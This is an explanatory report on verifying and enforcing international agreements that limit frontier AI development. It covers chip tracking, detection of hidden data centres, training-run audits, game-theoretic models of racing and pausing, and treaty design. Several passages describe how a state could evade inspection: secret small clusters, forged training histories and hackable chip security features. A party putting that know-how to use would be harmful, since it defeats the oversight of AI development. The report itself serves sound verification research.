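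*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) divides verification into two checks: whether every owner of a large group of AI chips has declared it, and whether the declared chips are used as their owners say. A government that wants to cheat will try to evade the weaker check. If inspectors had a 95 per cent chance of catching a false report about a declared data centre but only a 40 per cent chance of finding a secret one, the government would build a secret one, and better equipment in the declared data centres would not help inspectors find it.

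*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements and finds that they concentrate on controlling known chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think the search for hidden data centres is the part most likely to fail.

### How many chips a banned run needs

The larger a banned training run has to be, the easier it is to find. Take a run of 10²⁶ FLOP that lasts 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, on chips that each perform 4×10¹⁴ useful operations per second. That is about 40 per cent of the H100's peak, because chips in a real run rarely reach full speed. The number of chips is:

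10²⁶ ÷ (4×10¹⁴ × 7.8×10⁶) ≈ 32,000

A training run on about 32,000 chips, at 1.4 kilowatts each, draws about 45 megawatts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) gives a similar rate, about 130 megawatts for 100,000 H100s. A 45-megawatt data centre is hard to hide, but a developer could spread the run over a year and use only about 8,000 chips and 11 megawatts.

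Better algorithms further reduce the computation a training run needs. Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, with a range of about two to five times. The last row below assumes a much faster rate, which might be reached if AI systems took over most of the research.

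| Yearly gain in efficiency | Chips needed after two years | Power | Time until the run needs fewer than 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 8,000 | 11 MW | 20 months |
| 3 times | 3,600 | 5 MW | 13 months |
| 5 times | 1,300 | 1.8 MW | 9 months |
| 10 times | 320 | 0.45 MW | 6 months |

Koopmanschap and Barten judge that investigators can find most data centres with about 10,000 H100s or more if nobody is trying to hide them. At the middle rate, a 90-day run would need fewer chips than that about 13 months after the agreement took effect. The other rates move that date several months earlier or later, but it always falls within two years of the agreement taking effect. Newer chips also use less power for the same work. Scher and Thiergart put that gain at about 1.6 times a year, which would cut the 5 megawatts in the second row to about 2.

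The table may exaggerate the problem. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites evidence that several of the most important advances bring different gains at small and large scale, so a small secret run might not get the full benefit.

### Finding every chip

Researchers have proposed seven main steps. The first three are for finding the chips, the next three are for checking how they are used, and the last can help with both.

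| Step | What inspectors would need | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Production records | Output and shipping data from chip factories | Outsiders can trace many chips; international monitoring is only proposed |
| Chip registry | Each chip's serial number, owner and location | Proposed |
| Data-centre inspection | Satellite images, electricity data, access to sites | Researchers already find large sites by satellite; visits are only proposed |
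| Workload checks | Power readings and network traffic | Designs and simulations |
| Partial re-running of training | Training data, settings and saved copies of the model | Laboratory methods, some of which researchers have fooled |
| Devices on or beside chips | Built-in security features or separate monitors | Some built-in features exist but are probably hackable; separate monitors are designs |
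| Intelligence and whistleblowers | Spies, intercepted messages, interviews, reports from staff | Long used for other weapons and ready to use for AI |

Inspectors could use production records to work out how many advanced AI chips exist. TSMC makes almost all of them, and only three companies produce the special memory these chips need. Inspectors at these few plants could count each new chip and track it to its buyer. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier chips is infeasible today, so anyone trying to cheat would more likely divert chips in transit or use chips that left the factory before the counting began.

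There are many older chips. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. That would be enough for about 30 runs using 32,000 chips each.

A chip registry would record who has each chip and where it is. Owners would report every sale, move or breakdown, and inspectors would ask to see a random sample of chips. An owner who can't produce a chip may have resold it or moved it to a secret site. Owners could also report working chips as destroyed, so *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) suggests investigating any large loss.

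**Data-centre inspection** starts with finding the buildings. Large data centres are easy to spot from above because they need rows of cooling towers. In a small sample, one researcher's image-recognition software found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones. Smaller sites are harder to spot because one with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre shipping container. Electricity records are of limited help, because smelters and paper mills also draw steady power day and night.

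These limits apply to owners who aren't hiding anything. Koopmanschap and Barten say that if a government disguises the site, nobody can rule out a secret cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. They also admit that their 10,000-chip limit for undisguised sites rests on a single public analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better. Some people have suggested that states might hide data centres under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) noted that nobody had seriously investigated how to detect them.

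Once inspectors have found a site, they could count its chips, compare serial numbers with the registry and install tamper-evident cameras. Several proposals would add challenge inspections like those in the Chemical Weapons Convention.

### Checking what declared chips do

The same chips can train a banned model or answer customers' questions, so knowing where they are isn't enough.

**Workload checks** compare chips' behaviour, measured from the outside, with the job their owner declared. If the chips use more power than the job needs, or finish it suspiciously slowly, they may be doing something else as well. Baker and colleagues also propose sampling the data that chips exchange. Power readings are limited by their margin of error. If they were accurate to within 5 per cent, a company with a million chips could hide the work of 50,000, which is more than the whole banned run needs.

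**Partial re-running** looks for evidence of the training itself. Shavit's version works as follows:

1. At random moments, each chip's built-in software saves the part of the model in its memory. It records a hash, a short code that would change if anyone altered the saved data.
2. The developer keeps a history of each training run, including the data in order, the settings and copies of the model at intervals. It gives the inspectors only hashes of these files.
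3. Inspectors pick chips at random, check them for tampering and read the recorded hashes.
4. For each hash, the developer has to show which run it came from. A computer that both sides trust repeats a few short stretches of that run and checks that the results roughly match. They can't match exactly, because the hardware introduces small random differences.
5. The same computer then checks whether the run broke any rule, for example by using too much computation or forbidden data.

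Inspectors need only a sample of chips, just as nuclear inspectors need only a sample of containers. If a banned run used a share *q* of a company's chips, the number to inspect for a probability *p* of picking at least one of them is:

n = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − q)

Suppose a company has a million chips and used 32,000 of them for a training run. Inspectors would have to check about 70 chips at random to have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one from the run. If better algorithms cut the run to 3,600 chips, they would have to check about 640. This assumes that every chip in the run kept an accurate record.

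Shavit's full formula also accounts for how often chips save records and how long the training run lasts. He estimated that 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the IAEA had in 2021, would have a 90 per cent chance of catching a run of 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere in the world within 30 days of its end. He assumed the world had ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100.

The fourth step remains unsolved. A developer might forge a training history that leads to the same model, and researchers have fooled early versions of a closely related method. A government could also afford to spend more on the forgery than on the original run. Shavit suggests making developers commit to their data and settings before training starts, when they can't yet know what the chips will record. Committing in advance is harder when a model generates its own data during training, as in much reinforcement learning.

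**Devices on chips** could give inspectors the clearest view. One existing feature, secure boot, restricts a chip to approved control software, which could include software that keeps the records inspectors need. Baker and colleagues expect current versions to be hackable, citing an Intel report that counted 55 vulnerabilities in such security features from Intel and AMD in 2024. Hardware flaws usually can't be repaired after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

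Engineers could go further and build chips that slow down unless they regularly receive a digital licence. Even a hidden data centre would become useless without one. But whoever issued the licences could also cripple a rival's economy, so some designers would require several parties to approve any shutdown.

**Devices beside chips** avoid some of these problems, because technicians could add them to existing data centres. Each side would have to check that the other had not built a spying tool into them. Baker and colleagues suggest using open designs, physically scanning the devices and dismantling a random sample.

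**Intelligence and whistleblowers** can help at every stage, and states could start using them immediately. A technician might report a false declaration, or a spy might find a building that satellites missed. Scher suggests offering rewards, as well as asylum for whistleblowers and their families. His model for the rewards is the American financial regulator's scheme, which gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010.

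A party that breaks the agreement can best avoid exposure by keeping its team small and loyal, which is easier with smaller training runs. As with nuclear programmes, other countries also give less weight to a spy's report than to an inspector's finding.

### Verifying limits on research

Better algorithms make any fixed limit on computation less effective, so some people who want to halt progress towards superintelligence would also restrict research. Scher, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examined how inspectors could verify compliance with such a ban and listed 28 methods. He left open which research to forbid.

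Research is harder to detect than training because much of it requires few chips. Scher cites a 2025 study which found that developers had needed fewer than eight H100s for about half of the algorithmic advances behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. At 1.4 kilowatts each, eight chips draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as four electric kettles. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

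But ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, so a secret group would eventually want more chips. Scher suggests that inspectors review the code of training runs on monitored clusters for new methods. The group would then have to use hidden chips for its large runs too.

The number of people who can advance the frontier is also small, probably in the tens of thousands. Inspectors could interview them, station auditors in their companies and have software scan their code for banned work. Scher guesses that making such research a crime would cut worldwide effort to 1 to 10 per cent of its previous level. If progress slowed in proportion, a cut to 10 per cent would stretch the 13 months in the earlier calculation to more than ten years. Progress would probably slow less, because the people who carried on could choose the most promising ideas.

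This advantage may not last. Scher expects AI systems to do much, perhaps all, of the research by the time an agreement takes effect. A secret project would then need chips but few people, leaving fewer potential whistleblowers. He considers secret data centres the hardest problem.

A ban on research would also be harder to define than a limit on computation. Inspectors can add up FLOP, but to enforce a research ban they would have to judge whether a new method for training a cheap medical model would also help to train a dangerous one. Some verification methods could also do serious harm. Lie detectors are unreliable, and a government could use monitoring of scientists' computers to suppress legitimate research or political opponents. The methods that states could adopt soonest are whistleblowing, interviews, ordinary intelligence work and signed statements from employees that no banned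 research is under way, although a competent cheat could easily arrange false statements.

### Two theories of arms control

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) argues that rivals seldom agree to limit weapons because of a trade-off in monitoring. Inspections must reveal enough to reassure the other side, but what they reveal can also help that side attack or catch up. If no level of inspection can provide the reassurance without giving this help, the rivals reach no agreement, even when both would save money by arming less. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a mathematical model of an AI pause, cites this theory but counts only the resources that monitoring uses, not the danger of exposing secrets.

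The trade-off is probably mild for counting chips. A list of data centres could help an enemy choose targets, but the United States and Russia accepted a similar danger when they told each other where their missiles were. The trade-off is much worse for checking what the chips do, because an inspector who could read a model's parameters could copy them and give a rival the model itself. Soft covers let inspectors count warheads without seeing their design, but checking a training run requires examining the data and the model. The theory therefore suggests that states would accept a chip registry long before they let foreigners inspect their training runs.

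*Dual Use Deception* (2023), by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, explains why the trade-off is worse for some technologies. It depends on how easily outsiders can tell military uses from civilian ones, and how deeply the armed forces and the civilian economy have integrated the technology. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses look alike, and a close look exposes secrets unrelated to the agreement when the technology is widely integrated. Arms control is hardest when both are true.

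AI seems to fit that description. Shavit notes that training a harmful model takes the same hardware as training a beneficial one, and that the two differ at most in code and data. The data centres that house this hardware also hold confidential data from banks, hospitals and perhaps armies.

An agreement could avoid part of the problem by limiting the size of training runs, whatever their purpose. Inspectors would need to know only whether a model's training had used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, not whether the model was for medicine or war. Few civilian projects are that large, so the limit would not affect most of the economy. But as the computation needed for a dangerous model falls, states would have to lower the limit, and inspectors would have to examine many more ordinary businesses. Vaynman and Volpe's theory therefore implies that an early agreement on AI has better prospects than a late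 one.

Neither theory has been properly tested on AI, because no states are known to have negotiated AI inspections. A treaty that let rival states check each other's training runs would be evidence against both theories, unless engineers had first found a way to run the checks without exposing secrets.

### Inspecting a model without seeing it

Several designs try to let inspectors test an AI model without exposing its secrets. The simplest is a trusted cluster, in which the inspecting side supplies and guards the computers and the developer controls everything that leaves the room. The developer brings in its model, the computers run the agreed tests, and only the results come out. If each result is a pass or a fail, a thousand tests reveal at most 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes. The parameters of a large model can fill a terabyte, so nobody could steal a model this way. But even one bit can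 be sensitive, for example if it shows that a military model can break into a certain kind of network.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a way to monitor a working data centre. A device on every cable to the outside world computes hashes of the data that passes through and sends only those hashes to the inspectors. A glass splitter gives the operator a copy of that signal, so the operator can confirm that nothing else is leaking out. Later, the inspectors pick hashes at random, and the operator has to supply the matching data to a secure facility, which repeats the computation without showing the inspectors the data. If one record in a thousand were false, 3,200 random checks would have about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record.

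The design doesn't rely on a processor that both sides have to trust, which matters because a rival may have tampered with a chip during manufacture. Nobody had built it by mid-2026. The team's software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a single cable at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100,000 megabits per second. Cankaya and colleagues argue that existing network equipment works at such speeds, and they expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team of engineers.

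The third approach, Confidential Computing, is the closest to real use. It uses security features in the chip to run an agreed program on encrypted data from two parties, without either seeing the other's data. AISI has piloted it with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy tools. The pilot shows that a government can test a company's model confidentially when both want the test to succeed. A rival state would have much more reason to attack the chips, and Baker and colleagues doubt that current versions would withstand such an attack.

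All three designs could ease the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe, but only for declared computers. States would still depend on satellites and spies to find secret ones, as the United States and Russia did under New START. Unlike missile bases, computers get smaller every year, which would make secret ones harder to find.

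## When states gain by agreeing, and what keeps them to it

Whether two rival governments want an agreement depends on what each expects to gain from restraint and from racing, and on what it expects the other to do. Inspectors can tell each government whether the other is cheating, but they can't make either one want an agreement.

### Two games with the same moves

Suppose two states each decide whether to restrain frontier AI development or race. If both restrain, each gets 3 points. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. In a catastrophe, each state would lose 100 points, whoever caused it. The numbers are invented.

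Say both governments put the chance of catastrophe at 1 per cent if one state races and 1.5 per cent if both do. After subtracting the expected cost, the payoffs are as follows, with X's first:

| | Y restrains | Y races |
|---|---|---|
| X restrains | 3, 3 | −1, 4 |
| X races | 4, −1 | 0.5, 0.5 |

X and Y are in a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better by racing, whatever the other does. They both race and get 0.5 each, although they could have had 3 each if neither raced.

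Now suppose both governments believe the risks are three times as high, 3 and 4.5 per cent:

| | Y restrains | Y races |
|---|---|---|
| X restrains | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |
| X races | 2, −3 | −2.5, −2.5 |

X now prefers to restrain if Y restrains, and to race only if Y races. Game theorists call this a stag hunt or trust dilemma, after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but each will hunt a hare instead if he doubts the other. Here X should restrain if it thinks there is at least a one in three chance that Y will. Reassurance may be enough, without any penalty for cheating.

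At 5 and 7.5 per cent, a state does better by holding back even if its rival races (−5 rather than −5.5), so neither state needs a treaty to hold back.

A difference of a few percentage points in perceived risk therefore changes the problem the governments face, and nobody can measure that risk well. Cooperation also requires both governments to accept the second table. If Y accepts the first, it will race whatever X does, and X's best reply is to race too.

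Researchers disagree about which game describes AI. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that it is a trust dilemma. They reason that the United States might race because it believes superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, but that the same belief implies a race could provoke a great-power war or end in loss of control.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model the choice formally and find that either game can arise, depending on how bad states think losing control would be. They also find an asymmetric case, in which the leading state is frightened enough to pause but the laggard takes the opportunity to race. A pause is easier to sustain when the prize for winning is smaller or when states are unsure whether anyone can build superintelligence.

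This preprint has not been peer reviewed, and it assumes, based on surveys, that racing carries a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues cite expert statements, government actions and opinion polls as evidence that fear of losing control is growing. Petitions and polls are weak evidence of what the American and Chinese governments would give up.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes the opposite, that rivals will race no matter how large the shared catastrophe would be, because fear of coming second removes the value of waiting. The small game above can produce a similar result if one racing state creates as much risk as two, because X then gains no safety by holding back while Y races. But mutual restraint can still be stable in that version, so the pessimistic result needs a further assumption, such as neither state expecting the other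 to wait.

Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI and can change course as they go. Safety research advances at a fixed pace, and disaster becomes possible once the leading firm gets ahead of it. At low risk, the only equilibrium of the kind the paper mainly studies is for both firms to race. At high risk, racing is no longer an equilibrium, but keeping pace with safety research is. At intermediate risk, either outcome is possible.

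If the level of risk is constant, two evenly matched firms do better by keeping pace with safety research than by racing when the yearly hazard of disaster exceeds (1 − g) × k, where g is the speed of safety research as a share of top development speed and k is how fast both firms' profits grow when they race side by side. If safety research moves at half of top development speed and racing raises profits by 20 per cent a year, the threshold is a 10 per cent yearly hazard. This threshold is very high, partly because the firms in the model lose only their own profits in a disaster. A government that cared about its citizens' lives should have a lower one. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, but they did not model governments.

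### What rivals know about each other

An agreement with inspections tells each side how advanced the other is. In some models this knowledge makes a race more dangerous.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) proposed the best-known of these models. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works without disaster. "Enmity" measures how much a team minds losing, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as it minds a disaster).

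Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when μ is 2, which means that differences in capability can be up to twice as large as anything a team gains by dropping its precautions:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

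A team that doesn't know how it compares with its rivals has less reason to take risks with safety. Once everyone can see that two teams are nearly level, both cut safety to get ahead. More teams and greater hostility between them also raise the risk in most cases.

In this model the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck through a number they call decisiveness. When it is high, a small lead nearly guarantees victory. They found that sharing information about capabilities is riskier than keeping it private only in highly decisive races. In their main example the threshold is a decisiveness of about 6, where a lead of 0.1 gives a state about a 65 per cent chance of winning. Below that threshold sharing is safer, because states that learn they are far apart compete less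 hard.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders boasted about their missiles without offering proof, and the US Air Force believed it was far behind. By the time the Americans learned the truth in 1961, they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The launch of Sputnik alarmed the United States instead of reassuring it, because it showed that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead in space, and the United States hurried to catch up. The researchers chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases don't test it.

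If AI is a close and decisive race, this would be an argument against telling rivals exactly how capable one's models are. But in both models, states choose their safety level once and can't make an agreement, so they can't use information to check promises. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms watch and respond to each other, secrecy makes it more tempting to break a shared pause, because a firm that can hide its progress for longer builds a bigger lead before its rival reacts. An agreement could perhaps get most of the benefit of transparency by revealing little more than whether each side is keeping to the limit, as some of the inspection designs described earlier try to do.

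### How likely detection has to be

In a prisoner's dilemma each state is tempted to sign and then cheat. Suppose that cheating, compared with complying, gains a state B if nobody detects it in time and costs it C if somebody does. If p is the chance of timely detection, the expected gain from cheating is:

(1 − p) × B − p × C

The state has no reason to cheat if this is zero or less, which gives:

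p ≥ B ÷ (B + C)

If B is 4 and C is 1, the chance of detection must be at least 80 per cent to deter a violation. If the other states can raise C to 4, 50 per cent is enough. If a state loses nothing by getting caught, even near-certain detection will not deter it.

Penalties can therefore partly make up for weak inspection, which is useful for AI because no known method can guarantee finding a hidden data centre. Timely detection is just as important, since a state caught after it has won the advantage still gets B.

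The formula assumes that governments know these numbers roughly. A leader who wrongly thinks his secret site is undetectable will cheat even if p is high. Repeated penalties for false alarms may also make a state lose patience with an agreement.

### Why a pause may get harder to keep

Gan built a detailed model of how the time available to respond changes during an AI pause. In the model, a leading country and a follower six months behind it both stop improving their AI models but continue safety research. Their computing power keeps doubling every six months. The longer the pause has lasted, the more chips the follower has if it secretly restarts, so the sooner it reaches the leader's frozen level.

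If the trailing country broke out at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up with the leader. After a year of compliance it would need 8.61 months, and after two years 5.74, even though the gap between the two countries' models would not have changed. The leader would have to detect the breakout and restart its own programme within that time.

Gan scores mutual restraint at 2.5 for each country, a successful breakout at 3.2 and an open race at 1.0. A country caught in time ends up in the open race. In the simple formula, B is 0.7 and C is 1.5, so a 32 per cent chance of timely detection is enough to deter cheating. This threshold is far below 80 per cent because Gan assumes a small gain from cheating and a large loss from getting caught.

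Each country must also gain at least as much from cooperating as it gives up for monitoring. If inspectors would discover a breakout at an average rate of m times a month, their chance of discovering it within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). For this to reach 32 per cent, m × w must be at least 0.383. Each unit of m lowers each country's payoff by 27 points, and neither will give up more than the 1.5 points it gains from cooperating, so m can't exceed 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056. The response window must therefore be at least 0.383 ÷ (1.5 ÷ 27), or about 6.89 months. After month 18.9, the follower's catch-up time falls below this minimum, and the countries can no longer sustain voluntary cooperation.

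| What changes in the example | Last month in which both would cooperate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

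If monitoring cost half as much, the date would be the point at which the model stops applying, because the 36-month pause would end before a breakout could succeed. Matched safety research helps by making cooperation less risky and so more valuable. From the start, a follower with equal computing power could catch up in 4.4 months, less than the critical window. Halving the cost of monitoring would shorten that window to 3.45 months, so an agreement between such close rivals could at least begin.

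These dates depend on illustrative inputs and are not forecasts of how long a treaty would last. Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost as illustrations and says that no evidence guides some of them. The six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes AI scenarios and forecasts. When Gan replaces his assumed risks with those his own simulation produces, cooperation can be supported only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. With a lower overall risk of catastrophe, it lasts barely past the first day.

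The model also assumes that a follower gains something valuable by overtaking the paused leader. In Gan's simulation, however, a follower that overtakes during the pause still loses the race to the final milestone after the leader restarts, so overtaking gains it nothing if only that milestone matters.

Even if all the numbers were right, deterrence would give limited protection. At the 32 per cent level, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Reducing that to 10 per cent at the start of the pause would take about six times as much monitoring, far more than either country in the example would accept. A government that fears an irrational or overconfident rival would find this agreement inadequate.

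The general mechanism is more convincing than the dates. If secret breakouts get faster while a pause continues, an inspection schedule that was adequate in the first year may be too slow in the third. States could inspect more often as the pause goes on. In the model, breakouts get faster because computing power grows, so states could also limit that growth, though chips for ordinary customers would then become scarcer.

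### Making cheating costly

In Gan's model, the only penalty for cheating is that the other side starts racing again. Treaties can add other incentives, as the Montreal Protocol of 1987 did by combining a trade penalty with payments. Under the protocol, states have phased out nearly all the main chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

Members had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from countries outside the treaty and later stop exporting to them. They also restricted imports of refrigerators and other products containing the chemicals. A country that stayed out would lose both suppliers and customers, and would lose more of them as more countries joined. The threat to restrict trade was credible because members that carried it out also protected their own companies from outside competition.

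Poorer countries got an extra ten years to comply. In 1990 members also agreed to create a fund, paid for by rich countries, to cover the additional costs of switching to other chemicals. China and India had refused to join without such help, and joined in 1991 and 1992. When Russia missed the 1996 deadline for ending production of CFCs, the best-known of the restricted chemicals, donors paid to close its factories, and production stopped at the end of 2000.

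The treaty has also survived cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising for about five years. Measurements in South Korea and Japan traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions soon fell. Detection took years, but the response still worked because the extra emissions gave China no lasting advantage over other countries. A country that secretly developed AI in violation of an agreement might gain such an advantage before it was caught.

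An AI agreement could copy the trade rule by letting members sell advanced chips and cloud computing only to other members. The Montreal fund is a precedent for offering poorer countries access to AI in return for safety commitments. Such terms could bring in third countries because few companies make the chips. They would do less to restrain the United States or China, since each can hurt the other through trade.

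The ozone problem was also easier to solve. Industry was developing substitutes, and American officials calculated that phasing out ozone-depleting chemicals would benefit the United States even if it acted alone. A state that stops training larger models has no obvious substitute for the military or economic advantage it expects from them.

In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), Hoffman and colleagues gathered 224 studies of what treaties had achieved, on subjects from human rights to trade, and statistically pooled the results of the 82 with stronger methods. Treaties on trade and finance generally had their intended effects, while most others did not. According to the summary in *Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access*, enforcement was the only feature negotiators could change that might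 make other treaties more effective.

*International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, a 2016 plan for a similar review, uses "enforcement" broadly to include legal penalties, fines and "naming and shaming".

There are several reasons for caution about applying the result to AI:

- States choose which treaties to join. They may accept strong enforcement mainly when they already intend to comply, which would make enforcement look more effective than it is.
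- A study that compares members with non-members can't easily measure a treaty that nearly everyone has joined, such as the Montreal Protocol.
- Trade is unusually easy to enforce. If one country raises a tariff, the injured country can raise one in return. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* contrasts these reciprocal bargains with disarmament, where a breach by one state concerns all the others and treaties rely on independent inspection.
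- An average over many subjects may be a poor guide to an agreement between two nuclear powers.

The synthesis is still a good reason to doubt that an AI treaty would work without penalties for cheating, but it is weaker evidence that adding penalties would make such a treaty work.

### Two proposed agreements

Scher, who studied how to verify a ban on AI research, and several colleagues published a draft treaty in 2025. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The treaty would also restrict research and require owners to place any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips under monitoring. At $30,000 each, 16 H100s cost less than half a million dollars.

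According to Finke, the conditions for states to lift the limits include scientific consensus that methods for controlling superintelligence work, strong protection against misuse, and a global development project under international monitoring.

Plan A, from the AI Futures Project, starts later and allows much more development. As Gan describes it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They pause in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause each side declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and training takes place only in audited clusters. Research also becomes transparent.

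The 2025 draft would require states to give up capabilities they can already build, before most governments are convinced of the danger. Plan A asks for less at first, but its pause comes when a breakout could be most valuable. If computing power kept doubling every six months, as in Gan's example, it would grow about a thousandfold during the five-year pause. Plan A would then need either a limit on new chips or monitoring that became much cheaper over time. According to Fudenberg and Koh, the AI Futures Project has also described cooperation backed by the threat of sabotaging a rival's data centres.

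### When states may leave

States that expect their view of AI to change will be reluctant to sign a permanent limit. Finke distinguishes two ways to end a limit. A relaxation condition lets members raise it when development has become safer, and withdrawal lets a single state leave when it no longer wants to take part. None of the arms control and environmental treaties he surveyed sets conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose.

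A good condition for relaxing limits on AI development is hard to write. A fixed date is easy to verify, but developers can spend the final months preparing to race. Members could wait for a period without serious AI incidents, but someone who wanted to keep the limits could deliberately cause one, and a period without incidents under the limits doesn't prove that development would be safe without them. An expert council could judge the danger more accurately, but governments may not accept its judgement.

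Finke therefore suggests that states adopt the limits first and decide later how to relax them. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If members could not agree on these conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. The Vienna Convention of 1985, which preceded the Montreal Protocol, also left the details until later, but it imposed no binding cuts in the meantime, and Finke thinks AI moves too fast to go without limits while states negotiate.

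He would let a state withdraw after "extraordinary events" with four months' notice. The nuclear treaty START I required six months, the Paris climate agreement requires a year, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required two years. Japan gave notice under the naval treaty in 1934, and the limits on battleships expired at the end of 1936. The long notice period gave the other navies plenty of warning but did not keep Japan in the treaty.

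Finke's four-month notice period is based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. If a country outside the agreement bought enough chips to rival the members, they would need to be free of the limits before it finished building. But the clause would also help a member that wanted to break away, because the others would have only four months to prepare, while that member could use the time to complete preparations it had begun in secret. A longer notice period would give members more protection from each other but less from outsiders. Negotiators could reduce this conflict by keeping inspectors in place until the notice expires and letting all members restart on the same day.

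Leaving out the withdrawal clause would not necessarily keep states in. General treaty law sometimes lets a state leave a treaty that has no such clause, for example if circumstances have changed fundamentally. Other members may reject the state's reasons, as many did when North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but they can't easily make it return. Finke would omit the clause only if no outside state had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. Even then, a government that could not leave legally might cheat instead, and the other members would lose the months of warning that a formal notice provides.

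## Whether the risk can be managed without an international agreement

States may never sign an AI agreement with inspections, or may sign one and leave at a few months' notice. Whether they need an agreement depends on how much they could achieve without one. A leading country could use its lead to spend more time on safety, and rivals could threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects. Societies could make themselves more resilient to harm from AI. A large market such as the EU could set rules that companies also follow elsewhere, or companies could coordinate among themselves.

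### Spending a lead on safety

A country whose developers are well ahead can stop to test and repair its models before a rival overtakes it. Anthropic made a version of this argument in an essay on two scenarios for 2028. It argued that democracies already hold a substantial lead in computing power, and that their main task is to avoid wasting it.

The size of the American lead over China depends on what one measures. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a blog post, puts the American advantage in computing power at ten to one. The UN panel's figures for the largest AI supercomputers imply about five to one. Yet Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by only about seven months on average. If computing power alone determined the lead, and the computation needed for a given capability halved every year, a fivefold advantage would give a lead of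 more than two years. Chinese developers probably close much of that gap by learning from American research and models.

This dependence helps a leader that pauses, because a follower then has less to copy. In Gan's model, a 12-month pause by the leader alone cuts the chance of a global catastrophe from 80 to 29 per cent, compared with 27 per cent for a joint pause of the same length. This support for acting alone depends on the model's assumption that the first country to reach the final milestone also ends the danger from the other's programme, for example by intervening against it. Without that assumption, even a two-year pause by both countries leaves the risk at 79 per cent, compared with 7 per cent in the original model. All these figures come from an illustrative scenario in which AI is extremely dangerous to begin with.

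Ordinary precautions would use up very little of the lead. Astral Codex Ten guesses that current safety proposals would affect the race by 1 or 2 per cent. If that means 2 per cent less effective computing, the delay is about 11 days on the same halving assumption. The seven-month lead is about five times as long as Anthropic's six-week delay, but it belongs to the United States, not to Anthropic. OpenAI and Google are much closer behind Anthropic than any Chinese company is, so American developers can use the lead for a long pause only if a law or an understanding stops them from racing one another.

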